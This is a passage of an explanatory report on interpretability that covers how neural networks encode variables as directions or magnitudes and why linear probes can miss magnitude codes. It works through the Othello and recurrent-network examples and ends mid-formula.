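# How neural networks encode variables, and why linear probes can miss features stored as magnitude

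## Activation vectors and three ways to encode a variable

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from layers of simple arithmetic units, whose connection strengths are learned from examples. The network stores its intermediate results as lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. They often assume that a network represents a property of its input, such as the language of a text, as a direction in the space of possible lists. Networks can also store information in other ways, such as in the size of the numbers, and the linear probe, the field's most common measuring tool, can miss some information stored in these other ways.

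### Activation vectors, variables and features

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. A layer with *d* units produces *d* numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has vectors of 768 numbers. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space, and the arrow from the origin to that point has a direction and a length. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5.

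A variable is a property of the input or the task that can take different values, such as the colour of a lamp in a picture or the third token of a sequence. A variable exists whether or not a network represents it. A feature is a property that a network does represent. Researchers establish this by reading the property out of the activations or by editing them.

The literature uses "feature" less consistently than that. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function from an input text to a number. This definition doesn't depend on a particular model and is close to what this report calls a variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses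 it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" seemed too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. "Any property that humans understand" seemed too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structure might find a chemical regularity that nobody has named. They wrote with a third definition in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

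### Categorical, directional and magnitude codes

Suppose a network has only two units and must represent a lamp's colour and brightness. Every activation vector is then a point in a plane, and the network can encode the two variables there in several ways.

In a categorical code, each value has its own cluster, unit or discrete state, and the points between them have no meaning. For example, the network might produce vectors near (4, 1) for a red lamp, near (1, 4) for a green one and near (4, 4) for a blue one. The midpoint between red and green, (2.5, 2.5), does not represent yellow or any other color, and we would not expect the network to produce it.

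The purest categorical code gives each value its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses an example from neuroscience with four shapes in four colours. A "local" code uses sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. A network could instead have four units for colour and four for shape, and represent a red square by switching on one of each. Four binary units would also be enough, because they have sixteen on-off patterns, one for each coloured shape, but then no single unit would mean anything by itself.

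In a directional code, the value depends on the direction of the activation vector, or of a component of it. The two-unit network could arrange the colours around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), each a third of a turn from the next. The directions in between now carry meaning too. The vector (0.5, 0.87) lies halfway round from red to green and can stand for yellow. It is also the sum of the red and green vectors.

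In a magnitude code the value depends on size, and there are two kinds. One kind, the length code, uses the length of the whole activation vector. On the colour circle, a dim red lamp could be (1, 0) and a bright red lamp (3, 0), while a dim green lamp is (−0.5, 0.87) and a bright green one (−1.5, 2.6). The vectors for dim lamps have length 1 and those for bright lamps have length 3, whatever the colour. In this network, the vector's angle encodes colour and its length encodes brightness.

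A scale code represents a variable by the size of the vector's component along some direction, regardless of what else the vector contains. For example, suppose all lamps are white, and a vector lists a lamp's brightness and then its height above the floor. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, 0) describe equally bright lamps, because each has a component of 3 along the first axis. Their lengths are 5 and 3, so judging brightness by length would wrongly suggest that the first lamp is brighter. In a vector with hundreds of entries and many features, length and scale can differ much more.

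Magnitude here means the length of the activation vector, which doesn't have to match the size of any number the network represents. A network that handles prices could represent the price 3 by the vector (1, 0) and the price 300 by (−0.5, 0.87). Both vectors have length 1 and differ only in direction, so the code is directional. The bright red lamp's vector has length 3, but it doesn't represent the number three. A network might use longer vectors for larger numbers, but we would have to measure the vectors to find out.

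### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning became popular through word embeddings, vectors that a network learns for individual words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen", as if a single direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues turned such observations into a general claim with two parts. The first, decomposability, is that one can describe a network's activations in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. The second, linearity, is that each feature *i* has its own direction *W*ᵢ, and that the network represents several features with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on by the sum

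*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

If one feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 3, the activation vector is (2, 0) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 2.4). Only the scaling and adding of directions has to be linear. The network may need a long nonlinear computation to work out from the input whether a feature is present, and how strongly.

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this format. First, a unit that matches its input against a template naturally gives a larger output for a better match. Second, the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, because each of its units starts by computing a weighted sum. Third, separate directions may help a network apply what it learned about one feature to combinations it never met in training. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but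 it has vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are active at a time, a network can tolerate the slight interference between these directions and represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks tend not to use nonlinear codes, but they listed this as an open question.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Its meaning did not become more precise as its use grew. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that "networks represent features as directions" can be read weakly, as a claim about some or many features, or strongly, as a claim about all or the vast majority of them. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind,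 considered the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, and warned against treating the examples researchers had found as typical of everything a network does. Finding many linear features does not rule out nonlinear ones that nobody has looked for in the right way.

The problem with the weak version is instead that almost nothing could refute it. Whenever someone finds a feature with a nonlinear code, a defender can reply that the claim was only about some features, and not that one. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

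Garg and colleagues draw another distinction, between linear representation and linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented when they enter the activation vector as a sum, and linearly accessible when a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation, but Garg and colleagues prove that it need not be.

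### "How much" and "which value"

Olah, who was also a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, went back to its definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and called it confusing. It had run together the claim that every feature is one-dimensional and the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah regarded linear behaviour as the deeper idea and tied the term "linear representation" to two conditions:

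- **Composition as addition.** The network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** The network represents more or less of a feature by stretching or shrinking its vector.

Under Olah's proposal, a feature can take up several dimensions, as the colour circle does. Scaling a point on the circle traces out a ray that represents one colour at different intensities. All the rays start at the same zero point, which is the origin unless a constant offset moves it. Changing the colour requires turning the vector. For addition, the plane of the circle should be at right angles, or nearly so, to the vectors of other features, although Olah notes that this is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure how to formalise it or whether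 it belonged in the definition. The proposal was informal, and Olah expected it to change.

The condition on intensity matters most for magnitude codes. It allows magnitude to express how much of a feature is present, but not which value a variable has. Encoding brightness as distance along a colour's ray meets this condition. Suppose instead that a network stored the colour itself as a length, with red at (1, 0), green at (2, 0) and blue at (3, 0). Doubling the red vector should give a more intense red, but it gives green. Addition also fails, because red plus green gives blue.

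Whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. If the feature is "colour number", with the values 1, 2 and 3, then the vectors are multiples of one direction and the formula holds again. But green is not twice as much of anything as red, so the strengths in the formula are now only labels. A better test is therefore a variable whose values have no natural order but which a network still distinguishes by the magnitude of its vectors. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) presented a counterexample of this sort to the strong hypothesis, in small networks that store the tokens of a sequence at different scales instead of in different directions.

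### Probes, sparse autoencoders, interventions and normalization

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that reads a variable from a weighted sum of the activations. The researcher collects activation vectors for inputs where the variable's value is known, such as pictures of red lamps and green lamps, and fits one weight per entry so that the sum predicts the value. With weights (1, 0), a probe reads the white lamp's brightness correctly from both (3, 4) and (3, 0). A vector's length is not a weighted sum of its entries.

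A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not necessarily how the network encodes it. In the local code for coloured shapes, a probe can detect "red" by adding up the four units for red shapes, but Olah remarks that it would be odd to say this network has a "red" feature.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and, for every input, an activation strength that is usually zero. In the standard version described by Barez and colleagues, training minimises

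‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where *h* is the activation vector, *D* the dictionary, *z* the list of strengths and *λ* the weight of a penalty on their total size. Other versions simply keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Either way the output is a sum of directions multiplied by strengths, so the linear hypothesis is part of the design. The size of the dictionary is the researcher's choice, and it can affect the result. Smith imagines a model with three colour features and three shape features: an oversized dictionary might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, in place of the six.

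An intervention is an edit to a network's activations that tests whether the network uses what was changed. Researchers may add a multiple of some direction to an activation vector, change the vector's length, or replace part of it with the corresponding part from another input. Csordás and colleagues worked with networks that read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. If part of the network's state holds the third token, then replacing that part with its counterpart from another sequence should make the network repeat the original sequence with only the third token changed. Lee and colleagues stress that probes and interventions test different things. A probe can show that a feature has become readable at some point in the network, but an intervention is needed to find out whether later computation uses it.

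Normalization layers within the network directly affect magnitude. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector. Before a layer processes this vector, a normalization layer usually rescales it to a standard size. RMSNorm divides all entries by their root mean square, while LayerNorm subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation. Both then apply learned weights.

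If we ignore those weights, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13), so the two can't be told apart afterward, even though one was twice as long. Doubling only the first entry of (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which becomes about (1.18, 0.78) and remains distinguishable. RMSNorm therefore removes a pure length code but preserves a scale code as a proportion to the rest of the vector. The residual stream itself keeps its length, so a researcher who measures it before the normalization layer may find information that the next computation never receives.

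## What a linear probe can and cannot read

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. Such probes are now a standard tool, partly because a model this simple can compute little on its own, but that simplicity also limits what they can detect.

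For an activation vector *x*, a linear probe computes the score

*s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A classifier compares this score with a threshold, usually zero, while a regression takes it as the estimate. Moving *x* at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged, and moving *x* along *w* changes it at a constant rate. The score therefore can't be high at both ends of an axis and low in the middle.

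The average score of a class is *w*·*m* + *b*, where *m* is the mean of the class's vectors, so every linear probe gives two classes with the same mean the same average score. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *LEACE*, that when all classes share one mean, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. (A loss function measures the size of the errors, and convex ones include the squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.) The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class mean. A linear probe therefore does no better on the real points than it would if each of them sat at its class mean, and if the means coincide, it would give all those points the same score, as a constant guess does.

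A linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss can predict a variable better than a constant can if and only if the variable's classes have different mean activations. Belrose and colleagues used this result to build LEACE, an eraser that makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

### Two classes with the same centre

Suppose class A lies at −3 and +3 on one axis, class B lies at −1 and +1, and all four points are equally common. Both classes have mean 0 and differ only in their distance from it.

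The AUC is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ P(*s*₊ = *s*₋)

If class A is the positive class and the score is *x* itself, the point +3 scores above both points of class B and −3 scores below both. Class A therefore ranks higher in two of the four comparisons, and the AUC is 0.5. A negative weight reverses every comparison and a weight of zero makes every comparison a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 in both cases.

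Logistic regression turns the score into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) and minimises the cross-entropy. With *w* = 0 and *b* = 0, every point gets *p* = ½ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is the average of (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *y* is 1 for class A and 0 for class B:

¼ [(−½)(−3) + (−½)(3) + (½)(−1) + (½)(1)] = 0

The derivative with respect to *b* is also zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum, and logistic regression learns a slope of zero. A slope of 1 would raise the loss to about 1.18.

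A single threshold can still reach 75% accuracy. The rule "class A if *x* is above 2, otherwise class B" gets +3, +1 and −1 right and only −3 wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A researcher who fits a logistic regression to these points will report chance accuracy, while one who searches for the most accurate threshold will report 75% and may conclude that the network represents the class linearly, but with noise. Squaring the values moves class A to 9 and class B to 1, and any threshold in between separates them perfectly.

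### When a linear probe can read magnitude

In the coloured lamps example, vector length encoded brightness, with 1 for dim and 3 for bright. Because red, green and blue lie a third of a turn apart, the three dim vectors average to (0, 0), and so do the three bright ones. A logistic regression trained on all six lamps therefore learns nothing about brightness.

More generally, an activation vector can be written as *x* = *rv*, where *r* is its length and *v* is a unit vector giving its direction. If direction varies independently of length, the mean of all vectors with length *r* is *r* times the mean of *v*. If the mean of *v* is zero, this product is zero for every *r*, and a trained linear probe can't read the length. Otherwise, the mean moves further from the origin as *r* grows, and the probe can use this shift to estimate *r*.

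The simplest case a linear probe can read is a magnitude along a fixed direction. If all the lamps are red, their vectors lie on one ray from the origin, and a probe with weights (1, 0) returns 1 for a dim lamp and 3 for a bright one. A probe can read a scale code in the same way if the code is one-sided (the component never changes sign) and the rest of the vector doesn't interfere. Whether the probe works still depends on the data. The probe trained on red lamps returns −0.5 for a dim green lamp and −1.5 for a bright one, so it ranks the dim lamp as brighter.

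A linear probe can also read magnitude when activations are non-negative. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so their activations have no negative entries to cancel the positive ones. A probe with every weight equal to 1 computes the sum of the entries, which lies between ‖*x*‖ and √*d* ‖*x*‖, where *d* is the number of entries. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles the length from 5 to 10 and the sum from 7 to 14. The sum is only a rough guide to length when directions vary. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but their sums are 7 and 5. The residual stream of a transformer has entries of both signs, so this method doesn't generally work there.

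A linear probe cannot read a two-sided code like the ±3/±1 example because the positive and negative values cancel. Networks can produce such codes, for instance when a small classifier puts two features on one axis. A linear probe can also miss a middle band. Suppose a network represents low, medium and high brightness by the values 1, 2 and 3 on one axis. A probe for "medium or not" fails because the medium lamps and the other lamps both have a mean of 2. A three-class linear probe succeeds because it computes one score per class and picks the largest. The scores *x* − 0.5, 2*x* − 2 and 3*x* − 4.5 select the right class at each of the three values. Whether a linear probe finds a middle band can thus depend on whether the researcher trains one three-class probe or a separate yes-or-no probe for each class.

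*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that equal class means don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score. On the six lamps, the weights (−1, 0) give the bright lamps scores of −3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the dim ones −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The bright lamp scores higher in six of the nine bright–dim pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. But a logistic regression fitted to those lamps outputs a constant, so its AUC on them is exactly 0.5. In the ±3/±1 example, any choice of weights gives an AUC of 0.5, because both classes are symmetric about the same centre and each correctly ranked pair is matched by an incorrectly ranked one.

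### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe adds squares and products of the activations to the score:

*s*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Ax* + *w*·*x* + *b*

Here *A* is a symmetric table of weights, and *x*ᵀ*Ax* is the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ over all pairs of entries. The score *x*² − 5 separates class A from class B. Similarly, *x*₁² + *x*₂² − 5 is positive for bright lamps and negative for dim ones, whatever their colour. The linear term shifts the centre of the score. For example, −*x*² + 4*x* − 3.5 is positive at 2 and negative at 1 and 3, so it separates the middle band from the values on either side.

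*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem about equal means to quadratic probes. A quadratic probe trained with cross-entropy fails only if the classes share both their means and their covariance matrices, which record how far the activations spread in each direction. In the ±3/±1 example, the variances are 9 and 1, so a quadratic probe can use this large difference to separate the classes.

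The eigenvalues of *A* help to show what a successful quadratic probe has found. Any symmetric *A* has *d* eigenvectors *v*ᵢ at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ, such that

*x*ᵀ*Ax* = *λ*₁(*v*₁·*x*)² + *λ*₂(*v*₂·*x*)² + …

As the component along an eigenvector grows in either direction, the score rises if the eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative. One large eigenvalue among many near zero suggests a two-sided scale code along a single axis. If all eigenvalues are about equal, the quadratic term is roughly a multiple of the squared length, which suggests a length code. Neuroscientists use a related method, spike-triggered covariance, to analyze the responses of nerve cells.

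A positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size can also indicate an interaction between two directional codes. Suppose a network represents two yes-or-no variables on separate axes, each as −1 or +1, and the probe must tell whether they agree. The product *x*₁*x*₂ gives the answer, and its matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½. All four points have the same magnitude because they are equally far from the origin. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded two such variables in a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.501 and a quadratic probe 1.000. A quadratic probe that beats a linear one therefore shows that the class information isn't all in the means, but distinguishing a magnitude code from an interaction between two directional codes requires examining *A*.

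Language models contain class information that linear probes miss. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) took activations from the middle layers of 13 language models and tried to erase three variables: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response. After LEACE, a linear erasure method, had removed the difference in class means, a small neural network probe still beat guessing the majority class by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then took the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and removed its two leading eigenvectors from the activations, which cut the advantage to 8.9 points. Much of the remaining information therefore lay along two directions in which the classes differed in spread. It may come from magnitudes or from interactions, and the experiment did not test whether the models use it. Sycophancy was an exception,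 because linear erasure alone was enough to remove it.

Lee and Kondor also give a reason to prefer quadratic probes to other nonlinear ones. Two networks that always produce the same output scores can still have different coordinates in their final layer. Under mild conditions, an invertible linear map and a shift turn one set of coordinates into the other. A good family of probes should read the same things from both networks. Lee and Kondor proved that, among families built from a finite number of weighted terms, only polynomials up to a fixed degree have this property. Linear probes have degree one and quadratic probes have degree two. Some variables need a higher degree. For example, when labels alternate between points around a circle, each extra pair of points raises the required degree by one.

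For GPT-2 Small's 768-number vectors, a linear probe has 769 parameters and a full quadratic probe has 296,065, so overfitting is a serious risk with the quadratic probe. Lee and Kondor found such overfitting when they studied subject-verb agreement in three small Pythia models. They first trained linear probes on single words, then combined 60 of those probes' scores, 30 for the subject and 30 for the verb, to predict whether the two words agreed in number. A linear combination reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76, and a full quadratic one reached 0.82 to 0.87. A restricted quadratic probe, whose quadratic part was a single product of two weighted sums, did best, with 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe scored at least 0.995 on its training data, so much of what it fitted did not generalise.

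Quadratic probes also differ from linear probes when researchers use them to edit activations. *WAQS* (2026), which uses quadratic probes to steer language models, notes that the score rises fastest in the direction 2*Ax* + *w*, which depends on the current activation vector *x*. In the ±3/±1 example, raising *x*² means moving positive points up and negative points down, and adding the same vector to every point cannot do both.

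### Probes of length alone, and cosine similarity

A much smaller probe is enough to test for a length code. The researcher computes ‖*x*‖ for each vector and fits one weight and one threshold. With only two adjustable numbers, the probe can memorise little. It ignores direction, and it will usually miss a scale code, because one component contributes little to the length of a vector with hundreds of entries. The researcher can compare three probes, one trained on the length, another on the vectors scaled to length 1, and a third on the original vectors. If the first probe can read brightness and the second cannot, the code is a length code. If both can, length may simply be correlated with a directional code.

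Some common methods remove length before the probe sees the data. The cosine similarity between *x* and a reference vector *a* is

cos(*x*, *a*) = *x*·*a* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*a*‖)

and multiplying *x* by any positive number leaves it unchanged. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a probe of this kind among the types it compares. It scores a vector by its cosine similarity to the average positive example minus its cosine similarity to the average negative one. Applied to the lamps, any such score is the same for a dim red lamp and a bright red one.

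Scaling every vector to length 1 deletes a length code in the same way, and it can also distort a scale code. The white lamps (3, 4) and (3, 0) are equally bright, but after scaling they become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and the second now looks brighter. It is safer to standardise each entry across the dataset by subtracting that entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This applies the same shift and stretch to every vector, so a quadratic probe can still read whatever it could read before. Averaging over a text's tokens can also hide a length code, because long vectors that point in different directions may have a short average.

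A vector's length also depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching one axis can change which of two vectors is longer, whereas adjusting *A* in a quadratic probe can compensate for the stretch. In a transformer, the network's own coordinates are still special for measuring length, because RMSNorm divides the vector by its size in those coordinates.

### Does the probe find the variable or compute it?

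The usual objection to nonlinear probes is that a flexible enough probe can work out or memorise a variable that the network never represented. Lee and colleagues review several controls for this. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks with arbitrary labels, such as a random label for each word. A probe that does well on these must be memorising, and its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. Voita and Titov measured description length, which also reflects how much data a probe needs before it predicts well. Another simple control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights.

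Using only linear probes also has drawbacks. Pimentel and colleagues argued that a more powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present at all. White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, conclude that the right degree of flexibility depends on the research goal. When looking for a magnitude code, it therefore makes sense to try the smallest probe that can read the suspected code, such as a threshold on length or on the square of one component, before a full quadratic probe.

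Control tasks detect memorisation, but not a probe that computes a new variable from others the network represents. In the agreement example, a network may represent two variables and never compare them, yet a quadratic probe will predict with perfect accuracy whether they agree. It helps to check whether simpler variables, each readable with a linear probe, could explain the result, and then to intervene on the network.

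A network may still be able to use a code that a linear probe can't read. For example, the distance of *x* from zero is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so two units in the next layer are enough to compute it. A linear probe tests what a single weighted sum can recover, but most networks apply many nonlinear steps after the layer under study.

### The Othello case

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. A well-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal next moves from sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes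 did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so the researchers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect.

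| Probe | Accuracy at the start of the residual stream | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 37% | 37% |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

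The probe fails because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables, as in the agreement problem. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and the turn is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two is +1. Black discs lie on the "mine" side when it is Black's turn and on the "yours" side when it is White's, so over a whole game their average position is about the same as that of white discs. This also fits the figure of 75%. Li and colleagues found that always guessing "empty" is wrong for about 53% of squares, so about 47% are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right on about 73.5% of squares.

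The nonlinear probe may therefore have combined two linearly represented variables, ownership and turn, instead of finding a nonlinear code for colour. Interventions support this simpler explanation. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. An edit guided by the nonlinear probe took several optimisation steps and resulted in an average of 0.12 errors.

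*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. It removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square, then trained a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance. The paper concludes that the representation is unique. The test rules out another linearly readable copy, but a linear probe would not have detected a copy stored as a two-sided magnitude.

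Relabelling can't settle every dispute of this kind. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a physics model whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be more natural because Newton's law of gravitation uses the square. One could likewise call the ±3/±1 code linear by declaring the position on the axis to be the variable, but that choice would need support similar to the evidence for ownership in Othello. Using ownership as the variable there made the probes simpler and allowed precise edits to the model's behaviour.

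### Linear representation and linear readability

A linear probe can also fail on features that a network represents linearly, because such features aren't always linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues write the strength of feature *i* as *zᵢ* and its direction as *aᵢ*. They call the feature linearly accessible if some list of probe weights *bᵢ* makes *bᵢ*·*x* close to *zᵢ*.

The best probe weights for a feature need not point in the feature's own direction. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and strengths 2 and 3, which produce the vector (3.8, 2.4). Using (1, 0) as weights gives 3.8 for the first feature instead of 2, because the second feature adds 1.8. The weights (1, −0.75) are at right angles to the second feature's direction, so they remove its contribution and give exactly 2. To limit interference, a feature's probe weights should be nearly at right angles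 to the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's direction and its probe weights are almost at right angles.

With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. The probe for feature *i* returns

*bᵢ*·*x* = *zᵢ*(*bᵢ*·*aᵢ*) + the sum of *zⱼ*(*bᵢ*·*aⱼ*) over the other features *j*

If at most *k* features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and each can add an error of at most *μ*, the total error is at most about *kμ*. Keeping it below a fixed tolerance requires *μ* to shrink in proportion to 1/*k*. Random directions achieve an overlap of *μ* in roughly (log *m*)/*μ*² dimensions, where *m* is the number of features, so about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that this is close to the minimum for linear reading, which needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions.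 A nonlinear decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could produce the vector needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*).

For a million features with 100 active at once, *k* log(*m*/*k*) is about 900 and *k*² log *m* is about 140,000, ignoring constant factors. A layer could therefore hold a set of linearly represented features that no set of linear probes can read reliably. Giving each probe a threshold or a standard activation function such as ReLU barely changes the bound, because these functions preserve the order of the scores.

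A linear probe can fail because other features interfere or because the feature is stored as magnitude. Interference depends on how many other features are active, so if it is the cause, the probe should improve on inputs where few are. With a two-sided magnitude code, a trained linear probe stays at chance even when no other feature is active.

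## Recurrent networks that store sequence position as scale

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores information about it in a single activation vector, its state. To repeat the sequence afterwards, it must record which tokens appeared and in what order. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks can record the order by magnitude. Each token has its own direction in the state, and the size of the component along that direction depends on the token's place in the sequence. Linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes both failed to read this combination of direction and magnitude.

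### The repeat task

Csordás and colleagues trained networks on sequences of one to nine tokens, each picked at random from 30 symbols. The network receives a special symbol after the last token and must then output the same tokens in the same order. Each output is fed back to the network as its next input (autoregressive decoding). The training set had a million sequences, none of which appeared among the 5,000 test sequences.

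The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a vector *u* from the current token and the old state, and blends it into the state:

new state = (1 − *z*) · old state + *z* · *u*

The gate *z* has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A value of 1 overwrites the channel with the new input, and a value of 0 leaves it unchanged. The researchers tested five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 channels. The 48-channel networks repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, the 64-channel networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all. After the last token, the state is the network's only record of the sequence, so the researchers looked for the code there.

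### Searching for separate subspaces

Their first hypothesis, following the linear representation hypothesis, was that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that holds only the token at that position. If so, replacing the contents of the first-position subspace in the state for "m e t a" with those from "b o l d" should make the network output "b e t a".

The subspaces need not line up with the channels, so the researchers used a variant of distributed alignment search. They learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to one position or to none, training both to make the swaps succeed while leaving the GRU unchanged. The swaps worked every time in the networks with 1,024 channels, 91% of the time in those with 512, 18% of the time in those with 256, and almost never in smaller networks.

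The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. For "b e t a", the state would hold (b, e), (e, t) and (t, a), each in its own subspace. This suits autoregressive decoding, because a network that has just output "e" can look up the pair that begins with "e" and find "t". Pairs alone can't be the whole mechanism, because the networks also handle sequences such as "e t e a", in which two pairs begin with "e". Still, swapping the two pairs that contain a token worked 97% of the time with 256 channels, 54% with 128, and only 1% with 48 or 64.

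To check whether the failure in small networks came from a weakness in the method, the researchers trained GRUs that received only blank inputs while repeating the sequence. Swapping pairs in these networks worked 95% of the time with 64 channels, so the method can find subspaces in a state of that size when they exist.

### Storing tokens at different scales

A third hypothesis came from observing the gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, each channel's gate closes abruptly at a position that is the same for every input. The channel takes in tokens up to that position and then freezes. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates close gradually and together.

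A small example shows the effect of gradual closing. Suppose the gates of all channels are 0.9 for the first token, 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for the third, and that *u* depends only on the current token. The first token's vector enters with a factor of 0.9, and the next two steps keep 70% and then 90% of it, which leaves about 0.57. The second token ends up with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the third with 0.1. The final state is

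0.57*u*₁ + 0.27*u*₂ + 0.10*u*₃

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the tokens lie in layers of decreasing size. The first token is the largest, so the output classifier selects it. The network then receives this token as input and removes its contribution from the state, which leaves the second token as the largest. Repeating this step outputs the remaining tokens in order.

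The state is still a sum of scaled vectors, but it breaks Olah's condition on intensity because stretching a token's contribution from 0.27 to 0.57 changes its encoded position from second to first. Positions also don't have their own subspaces, since every position uses the same token directions. If the sequence begins with the same token twice, the two contributions add up to 0.84.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers replaced the token at position *j* by editing the final state *h*:

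*h*′ = *h* + *s*(*j*)·(new − old), with *s*(*j*) = *gγ*^*j* + *βj* + *b*

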